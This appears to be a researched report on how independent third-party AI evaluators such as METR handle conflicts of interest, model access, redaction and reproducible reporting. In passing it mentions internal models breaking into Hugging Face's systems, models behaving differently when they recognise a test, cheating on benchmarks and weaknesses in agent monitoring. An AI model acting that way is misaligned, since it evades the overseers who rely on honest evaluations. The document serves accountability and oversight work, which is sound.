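METR has gone further than most evaluators to keep developers' money out. It refuses even donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR promises to disclose in the report any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Its policy asks staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less.

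When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example and compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no and gave several reasons.

Gyges's most serious objection is that some METR staff have what METR itself calls "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks METR as a whole might have to withdraw under the same rule. Gyges also objects to METR's financial ties. The free tokens are worth millions of dollars, and some of METR's donations have passed through organisations linked to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky,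 works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

METR also has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot end its supervisor's access.

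METR has publicly addressed parts of this. Two days after Gyges's article, its spokesperson commented in Axios on Christiano's board seat. Years earlier, METR had said, in a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it did not intend to claim it provided meaningful oversight or accountability. That statement is too old to be a response to Gyges's charge that METR let Amodei's comparison stand. AI companies and safety officials offered Axios a more general defence, saying that the field has always been small and close-knit and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judge what its models can do.

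The evidence that best supports Gyges comes from METR. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option". This shows that METR adjusts its procedures to keep companies willing to take part, as the inequality would predict for an evaluator that needs access more than fees. But neither METR's acknowledgment nor Gyges's article shows that METR softened a finding.

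Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies METR's own test to the whole field. Investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. Many of the links he lists are indirect, and a grant from a charity whose donor owns shares in a developer is a much weaker tie than a fee from the developer. But METR's policy leaves METR to guess what a reasonable outsider would think. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which would let an outsider make that judgment.

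### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether payment changes findings comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

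The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their reports.

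Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up.

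Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not their client. So the difference between the systems was not simply due to some firms being more honest than others.

The experiment cannot show whether one of its changes would have been enough or all of them were needed. Random assignment removed the reward for leniency, repeat measurements raised the chance of detection, and the accuracy bonus gave auditors a financial reason to avoid mistakes. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure twice than a model's behaviour. Two AI evaluators may disagree because they used different harnesses, and a rechecker who overlooked this could punish an honest evaluator. The law also required the plants to submit an audit, whereas most developers can still decline or end an evaluation.

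### Rules for evaluators' staff

The simplest remedy is recusal, which keeps anyone with a conflict of interest out of the evaluation. Apollo Research requires it of staff with a financial interest in the company being evaluated. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a milder rule for the medical guidelines they write together. Panel members with ties to a drug's maker or a competing maker can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Bak-Coleman cites this rule as a model for AI.

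The objection to recusal is that it takes expertise away from the evaluation. In a team of four, the two people with former colleagues at the developer may be the only ones who understand its systems. Recusal also cannot resolve a director's conflict of interest, because the people who remain on the evaluation still report to that director.

A cooling-off period is a required wait between working for a company and evaluating it, in either order. Since 2002, US law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Scientific journals require disclosure of recent competing interests instead of imposing a ban. Bak-Coleman notes that PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

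A four-year ban would be drastic in AI. Four years before December 2026, ChatGPT was a few days old, so the ban would exclude nearly everyone who has built a current model at a leading developer. Disclosure over the same period would be a small burden, and it would have covered Cunningham's move from OpenAI to METR without keeping him off the report. A waiting period also needs a rule about shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees often cannot sell theirs for some time after leaving.

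Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate off a developer after a set period, as the UK requires of listed companies' auditors. Near the end of a fixed term, an evaluator has less to gain from leniency because its contract can't be renewed. But it may take months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, and rotation removes the evaluator just when that knowledge has become useful. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, the evaluator might also expect to return in a few years. US accounting rules reduce the loss of knowledge by requiring the lead partner to rotate every five years while letting the firm stay.

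### Rules for money

Regulators can stop an evaluator from selling anything else to a developer it assesses. The standard example of why this matters is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. US law now forbids accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit.

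The same ban in AI would force Epoch AI to choose between selling mathematics problems to OpenAI and testing its models. It would also be expensive for evaluators with few customers. For a company that makes testing tools, leading developers may be both the main buyers and the main subjects of its reports. Philanthropy could replace the lost income, but donors have interests too, as the dispute over Coefficient Giving shows.

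Pooled funds break the link between a particular developer and a particular evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. By their figures, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could provide the initial money.

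A voluntary fund lasts only as long as companies want it to. Kalkar and colleagues make this point about the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on removing posts. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, and the trust holds the board members' contracts. But the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust. If every contributor to a fund for AI evaluators disliked an evaluator's findings, they could let the fund run down without interfering in a report.

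Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies pay, as American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992. Under their plan, one body decides which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator collects the fees and assigns the work. Evaluators bid by submitting a test plan. The administrator first checks their skill, staffing and security, and compares prices only among those that pass. If several qualify, it uses rotation or open competition. A developer can object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but cannot pick a replacement.

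The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it submits its final assessment. Payment depends on whether qualified people carried out the agreed plan. The evaluator earns no bonus for a favourable result or for a long list of failures, since paying per failure would give it a reason to exaggerate. Part of the fund is reserved for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block.

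This proposal comes close to the Gujarat system, with outside assignment, central payment and rechecks. It also moves power to the administrator, whom evaluators would then have a reason to please. An administrator with fixed ideas about which risks matter could favour evaluators who agree with it. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this with an allocation committee whose members serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and step aside when they have one. Two of the paper's authors belong to Humane Intelligence, a firm that could receive work from such a fund, which is a reason to read the proposal carefully. However, the plan would also stop the firm from winning developers as clients directly.

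The larger difficulty is that, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, most of the bodies they describe have yet to be created or given the task. Meanwhile, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the company's own conditions for independence: evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition as far as its funding goes, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, seems unlikely to fully meet the second.

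## Access to models and the right to publish findings

An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer still needs the developer's cooperation. The developer decides what the evaluator can see and often has a say in what the evaluator can publish. It can therefore shape the conclusions of evaluators who are honest and careful.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 records of incidents involving its own AI agents, 30 of them serious. It gives an evaluator 300 records from the team with the best procedures, and none is serious. If the evaluator treats these as a random sample, it can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of incidents are serious, when the true figure is 3%. If the evaluator had drawn its own 300 records at random, the chance of missing every serious incident would have been about 1 in 50,000. Both samples are the same size, so the error came from letting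 the developer choose the records.

Publication terms can also mislead readers. Suppose an evaluator finds all of a company's 30 serious incidents, but its contract lets the company remove any figure that is not already public. The report can then call the company's record "mixed" without giving the count, and readers cannot judge whether the word is fair.

### What each level of access can support

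Anyone with an account can test a released model. Such tests support claims about the product customers use. Other people can also repeat them, which matters most to small evaluators without special access. But the tests come too late to affect the release, and they reveal nothing about how the company uses the model internally.

Before release, a developer may let an evaluator send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that most third-party evaluations of leading models have taken this form. Sometimes the evaluator gets a version without the usual refusals, which better shows what the model can do.

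Companies often give evaluators information along with API access, and evaluators may rely on it more than on their own tests. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and could read the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests, including one of open-ended research. But its preliminary assessment rested mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR listed its sources, so readers can take this reliance into account.

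Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three other limits of testing the final version of a model. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures and controls, which an evaluator cannot examine by sending the model questions. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research stood to gain from this argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper. The first two limits are still hard to dispute, because an API to the final model gives an evaluator no access to earlier use inside the company or to its procedures.

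Private documents let an evaluator check whether a developer's public statements match its own evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, Anthropic supplied its internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey about using its models. METR had earlier seen a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic removed before publication.

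In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa describes a case where such access made a difference. He reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the figure was to two.

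When evaluators rely on documents, the developer still chooses what they see. Embedded evaluators can reduce this problem. Charnock and colleagues define embedded evaluators' access as comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior researchers on alignment (making models behave as intended). This access covers live systems and staff as well as documents. An embedded evaluator who finds something odd in a log can ask the engineer responsible about it and then request related logs, which an outsider might not know exist.

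| Access | Claims it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | How the product behaves for customers | The test comes after release |
| API before release | What one version of the model can do | The company's own safeguards and internal use stay out of view |
| Private documents and interviews | Whether public statements match the company's evidence | The company usually chooses the material |
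| Embedded evaluators | How safeguards work in daily use | The company can still limit systems, time and publication |

### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard (Stosz et al., 2025), gives evaluators a common set of terms to ask for. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access to the system under test and openness about how it did the work. The accompanying checklist lets readers compare the conditions of different evaluations without finding each contract.

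The standard is meant as a minimum. An evaluator can meet it with a short test through an API or with months of work inside a company, and those two evaluations deserve different amounts of confidence. Readers also cannot tell from a completed checklist whether the evaluator chose a valid test or interpreted the results correctly. The standard may be most useful in negotiation, because a small evaluator who is offered poor terms by a developer can point to a shared standard instead of seeming to make a special demand.

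In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to deal with the difference in confidence. At the first level, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and takes much of what the company provides on trust. At the higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and depend less on the company's word. At the fourth, verification is continuous and would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

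On this scale, an evaluator with employee-like access may still fall short of a high level of assurance because it may be unable to tell whether the records it sees are complete. To reach the upper levels, it needs some way to check the developer's information against a source that the developer does not control.

The levels describe how sure the auditor can be, but a reader of the published report may be much less sure. If an auditor examines everything but can publish only a one-line conclusion, the reader has to take it on trust. Deeper access can even widen this gap, because the most revealing evidence is often what a company most wants to keep private.

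### From pilots to pledges

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several that were previously unknown. This is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can find real problems, although one person could cover only a small part of the company's work in three weeks.

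The second assessment took place at OpenAI in July and August, after internal models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days, but they had less access than employees. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The incident produced so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

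Safety policies left outside testing largely to developers' discretion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promised them "when available and feasible". In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged employee-level access on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

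Evaluators welcomed the pledges but worried about the details. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of September, warned that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. Apollo Research proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This would make selective access easier to notice. For example, if a company claims that it monitors all its agents, an evaluator that can see only half of them can't confirm the claim.

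Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, supports outside evaluation but thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. If so, secrecy does more harm in AI than in a mature field such as accounting, where an auditor applies established rules and a short opinion has a known meaning.

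By October the argument had turned to publication, which Reuters covered in a report on October 13. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the six METR employees could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of the risk analysis.

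A company can give up its veto and still keep a redaction right, the contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's published report. The evaluator can then always publish its conclusion but may have to leave out the reasons for it.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November for what it called a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for its choice of partners and for acting voluntarily, but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

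OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found that plausible. But the accord commits companies to less than Altman had promised, since a company can work with an outside evaluator without letting it see what employees see. Mowshowitz took OpenAI's silence about the September pledge as a sign of retreat. He hoped the pilots would lead to something stronger, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

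### What the contracts allow

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the November agreements. Both agreements are shorter-term than the continuing arrangement Amodei promised, and differ considerably from METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Staff and duration | Publication terms |
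|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model's ability to do AI research | Ten business days of API access | Anthropic could review and edit the text; METR approved the final version |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn assessment | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose this and whether findings depended on it |
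| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them | Six people for four months | Public reports; Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site | Independent findings for the company and the public |

If all six of its people work full time, Apollo Research will put in about 24 person-months, compared with a little over six for METR's autumn assessment. It will look at training, evaluation and internal use of models, under what it calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, a narrower subject that suits a short visit. Checking the tests' validity from inside the company could improve every later self-reported result that uses them.

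A right to edit is potentially wider than a right to redact, because an editor can change the tone or emphasis of a sentence without a trace, while a redaction leaves a gap. METR had to approve the final text about Mythos 5.1, so it could have refused a misleading change. But the finished version appeared in Anthropic's own system card, and readers could not compare it with METR's draft.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower arrangement than any of these. The evaluator would keep editorial control and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer would see the report first and could remove only sensitive information, within agreed limits, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would then state whether the redactions were material to its conclusions. During the assessment, the developer would have to provide any information the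 evaluator asked for or explain why not.

Apollo Research calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency". This right can improve an evaluation before publication, because a developer that wants credit for openness has a reason to agree to requests if readers may learn of a refusal. The developer also gives up little by granting the right, since reporting that an evaluator asked for certain logs and did not get them reveals no trade secret. A small evaluator with little bargaining power might do better to insist on this right than to fight over every possible redaction.

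### METR's November 2026 assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the best test so far of a right to disclose redactions. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI at the company. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, so most of the assessment took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access.

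Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study in which METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a speedup of as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times.

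METR published part of the quantitative case. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That may mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

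From these figures alone, a reader might accept that progress had sped up but could not tell whether its pace had barely changed or nearly tripled. METR also had to weigh other evidence to settle on a figure of about two, and Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders can repeat a benchmark analysis if the scores are public, but not a judgement that rests on confidential interviews and internal data.

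METR's report opens with a summary of the redactions, including Anthropic's stated reason for them. A table lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The report also describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though METR admitted that some were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information. In 2023, by comparison, METR's agreements with developers gave it no right to share its findings.

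METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that review too, so the published criticism is evidence that its redaction right did not work as a veto in practice. However, this is only one case, from a period when Anthropic wanted to be seen as setting an example on outside scrutiny.

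### The case for redaction and the case against

Developers have good reasons to keep some of what an evaluator sees private. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. It described the redactions in METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

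That reason has some force in this assessment. If Anthropic has found ways to use AI that double its rate of progress, publishing them could help its rivals do the same, which would worsen the problem that METR was investigating. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same redactions and could give the same reason. Readers cannot tell from the published report how much each motive contributed.

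Charnock and colleagues discuss two further worries. Evaluators on site may come across secrets unrelated to their assessment, and they may discover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. To protect secrets, the paper suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take out of the building. These measures don't require changing the final report. But employees may speak less freely to an evaluator if strict supervision means a manager is in the room. Fear of lawsuits is a much weaker reason for redacting findings than protecting secrets, because outside evaluators should be able to report misconduct.

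Critics argue that access alone does not give the public a reason to believe the findings. Soon after the September pledges, Brookings, an American research institute, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), asking how to ensure the results would be useful. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Brinsa complained that the November report gave the public "the verdict without the evidence".

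Brinsa's phrase is a little unfair to METR, which did publish its analysis of the benchmark scores and list what was missing. The broader criticism is harder to answer. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Most competent evaluators will reach the same conclusion from clear evidence, but ambiguous evidence leaves more room for an evaluator's own views, so readers have more need of a second opinion.

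### What a notice of redaction tells a reader

Whether a notice of redaction helps readers depends on how often developers redact for innocent reasons. Suppose one in five assessments turns up evidence that would embarrass the developer, and the developer redacts something in 90% of those assessments. Before reading a report, a reader would estimate a 20% chance that the assessment found embarrassing evidence. A notice that something was redacted, or that nothing was, should change that estimate by very different amounts in the three cases below.

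| Share of harmless reports that the developer also redacts | Chance of embarrassing evidence if the developer redacted something | Chance if it redacted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, the notice is a strong warning, and a developer with nothing to hide would want to avoid redactions. In the last row, the reader learns nothing from it. An assessment of how a company builds its models is probably closest to the last row, because almost any informative detail about that work is also a trade secret. The fact that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report is therefore little reason to think the missing evidence was unfavourable.

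METR's right to state whether its findings depended on the redacted information is more useful. METR told readers that the missing material was central to its conclusions, so they know how much of the argument they are taking on trust. They still have to believe that METR described the redactions fairly and weighed the hidden evidence well. The notice makes the report more honest, but much of the report's credibility comes from METR's reputation for skill and independence, so a little-known evaluator could publish the same notice and persuade few readers.

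METR's own account of its work is a reason not to rely on that reputation alone. METR admitted making some judgement calls with its working relationships in mind, including the "silent exit option" in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. As the name suggests, this option lets a company leave an exercise without the public learning of it. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the remaining results will make the industry look safer than it is, even if METR reports every one of them accurately and discloses any redactions.

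The same pressure could affect how an evaluator uses its right to disclose limits. It has to decide whether a redaction was important enough to mention and how plainly to describe it, when it may hope to work with the same developer again a few months later. METR used the right prominently in November, which counts in its favour, but readers cannot know whether a less established evaluator would do the same.

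American law on government secrets offers a model for reducing this dependence on the evaluator's reputation. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency that removes part of a document must generally mark where it did so and cite the legal exemption. If someone challenges the removal in court, a judge can read the withheld text in private. Developers could likewise label each redaction with a reason, such as security or trade secrets, so that readers could at least tell these two main reasons apart. A second evaluator with no stake in the first one's conclusions could read the full report under the same duty of confidentiality, then publish its view of whether the redactions were justified and whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. This would cost far less than repeating the assessment, because the second evaluator would need only the report and its supporting evidence.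 But the developer would have to let another outsider see its secrets, and without a legal duty it could refuse.

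## Publishing methods and data so that others can check

Unless a contract forbids it, even a two-person team can put its questions, scoring program and results online the day it finishes, without waiting for an accreditor, a regulator or a journal. This makes publication the main candidate to replace institutional review. But the work is checked only when someone outside the team reruns or rescores part of the test.

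### What a checkable report contains

Readers need more than the score and a description of the test to check a report. Each item below helps expose a different kind of error.

| What the evaluator publishes | Error a reader can catch |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and what it leaves out | A headline that goes further than the test |
| Model version, provider, date and settings | A comparison between different models or setups |
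| The tasks, or a fair sample with answers | A wrong answer key, or a task that nobody could solve |
| The scoring rules, including any instructions to a grading model | Good answers that the scorer fails, or empty ones that it passes |
| Transcripts of everything the model read and wrote | Crashes, refusals counted as mistakes, cheating |
| The number of runs and a confidence interval | A lead that chance could explain |
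| Failed and discarded runs | A best score presented as a typical one |
| A plan recorded before testing | A measure or threshold chosen to suit the results |
| A dated log of corrections | Silent changes, and old figures that people still quote |

Most published results lack some of the information others need to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 5,079 results from eight organisations on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Only 104 included the minimum settings needed to repeat them. Third parties, rather than developers, were mainly responsible for these omissions, because they produced every result for 383 of the 401 models.

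Disclosure is worse for tests of AI agents. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot study, rated papers that introduce benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method). The papers for four older benchmarks averaged 0.66 out of 1 for disclosure, and those for eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, so a small team could not tell in advance whether it could afford to repeat the test.

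Transcripts can show that a low score does not reflect a model's ability. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared, question by question, HELM's published records with new runs of three models on fourteen of HELM's tests. On one reasoning test, HELM's records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, each with a score of zero. When the researchers ran the model themselves, it wrote answers and scored slightly above zero. The fault was in how HELM's run had served the model, and the researchers could find it only because HELM had published the individual answers.

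A benchmark score from a single run can be far from the average. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, an agent benchmark, with the same 95 tasks and setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4%, partly because the grader, a language model, wrote new marking criteria for every run. An evaluator that published only its best run would have overstated the average by more than seven points.

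Recording a plan before testing, called preregistration, guards against selective reporting. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models on 20 independent measures. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one measure shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The evaluator could report only that measure. If it had named its main measure in a dated plan, readers would notice the switch.

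### Guidance on what to record and share

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide to automated evaluation in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's announcement, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), describes the guide as the network's first best practice document and says it is meant for third-party evaluators.

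Much of the guide deals with elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability. An evaluator that tunes on the same questions it reports will overstate the score. The guide therefore suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. Separating the questions protects against overstatement but makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator with 200 questions keeps 50 for the final result, the standard error of a 75% score doubles from about three percentage points to six. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and small evaluators with short tests may do better to use fewer questions for tuning.

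The guide also asks evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and any grading model, and to record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. They should label debugging runs so nobody confuses them with final runs. They should also check automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample, report uncertainty, and read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as the model looking up answers online.

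The guide recommends detecting a degraded copy of a model by comparing early results with the developer's scores and investigating large gaps. This is sensible, but an evaluator that looks for mistakes only when it disagrees with the developer will correct more errors in one direction than in the other.

The network's guide tells evaluators to keep their logs but does not tell them to publish them. It also does not cover interpreting results, designing new tests or most issues specific to testing agents. The Canadian AI Safety Institute addressed disclosure in a companion paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. The paper recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest.

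The paper warns that a model that answers 87 out of 100 questions correctly may be no better than one that answers 83. If the evaluator also publishes the result for each question, readers can compare the two models more precisely by looking only at the questions where their results differ.

Unlike the previous two documents, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives readers a way to grade a report. It proposes a standard for reports on whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, with 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The information must appear in the report itself, so readers don't have to search other papers.

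| | Network's guide | Canadian paper | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How to run an automated test | What to tell each audience | How to report chemical and biological benchmarks |
| Can a reader score a report with it? | No | No | Yes |
| Tasks and raw records | Keep full logs | Describe the data; hold some back | Publish at least one example question and answer per test |
| Sensitive details | Keep questions private to prevent memorisation | Share with trusted bodies | Have an independent body confirm them |
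| Conflicts of interest | Not covered | Disclose | Not covered |

Under the STREAM standard, a report should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, but few do. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria fully or partly, but none gave an example question, full details of elicitation or a condition that would falsify its conclusions.

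Their best example of why such details matter is a virology test. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden an increase in a potentially dangerous ability. A reader who knew the format could have suspected this.

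McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM rates the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A report on a badly designed test can therefore earn full marks if it describes the test well enough for readers to see what is wrong.

### Rechecking 60 items

A checker does not have to redo the whole test. Suppose an evaluator has scored 5% of its items wrongly, and a checker picks 60 at random and marks them again. The chance that all 60 have the right score is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

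1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The length of the test makes little difference to the chance of finding an error. For a test of 200 items, the chance is about 97%, because the checker never draws the same item twice. The error rate matters far more. If 1% of the scores are wrong, checking 60 items reveals an error just 45% of the time, and the checker would need about 300 items from a long test to reach 95%.

If a recheck of 60 items finds no errors, that is good evidence that the error rate is below about 5%. If it does find errors, it gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so the checker should then mark more items. Three errors in 60, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 14%.

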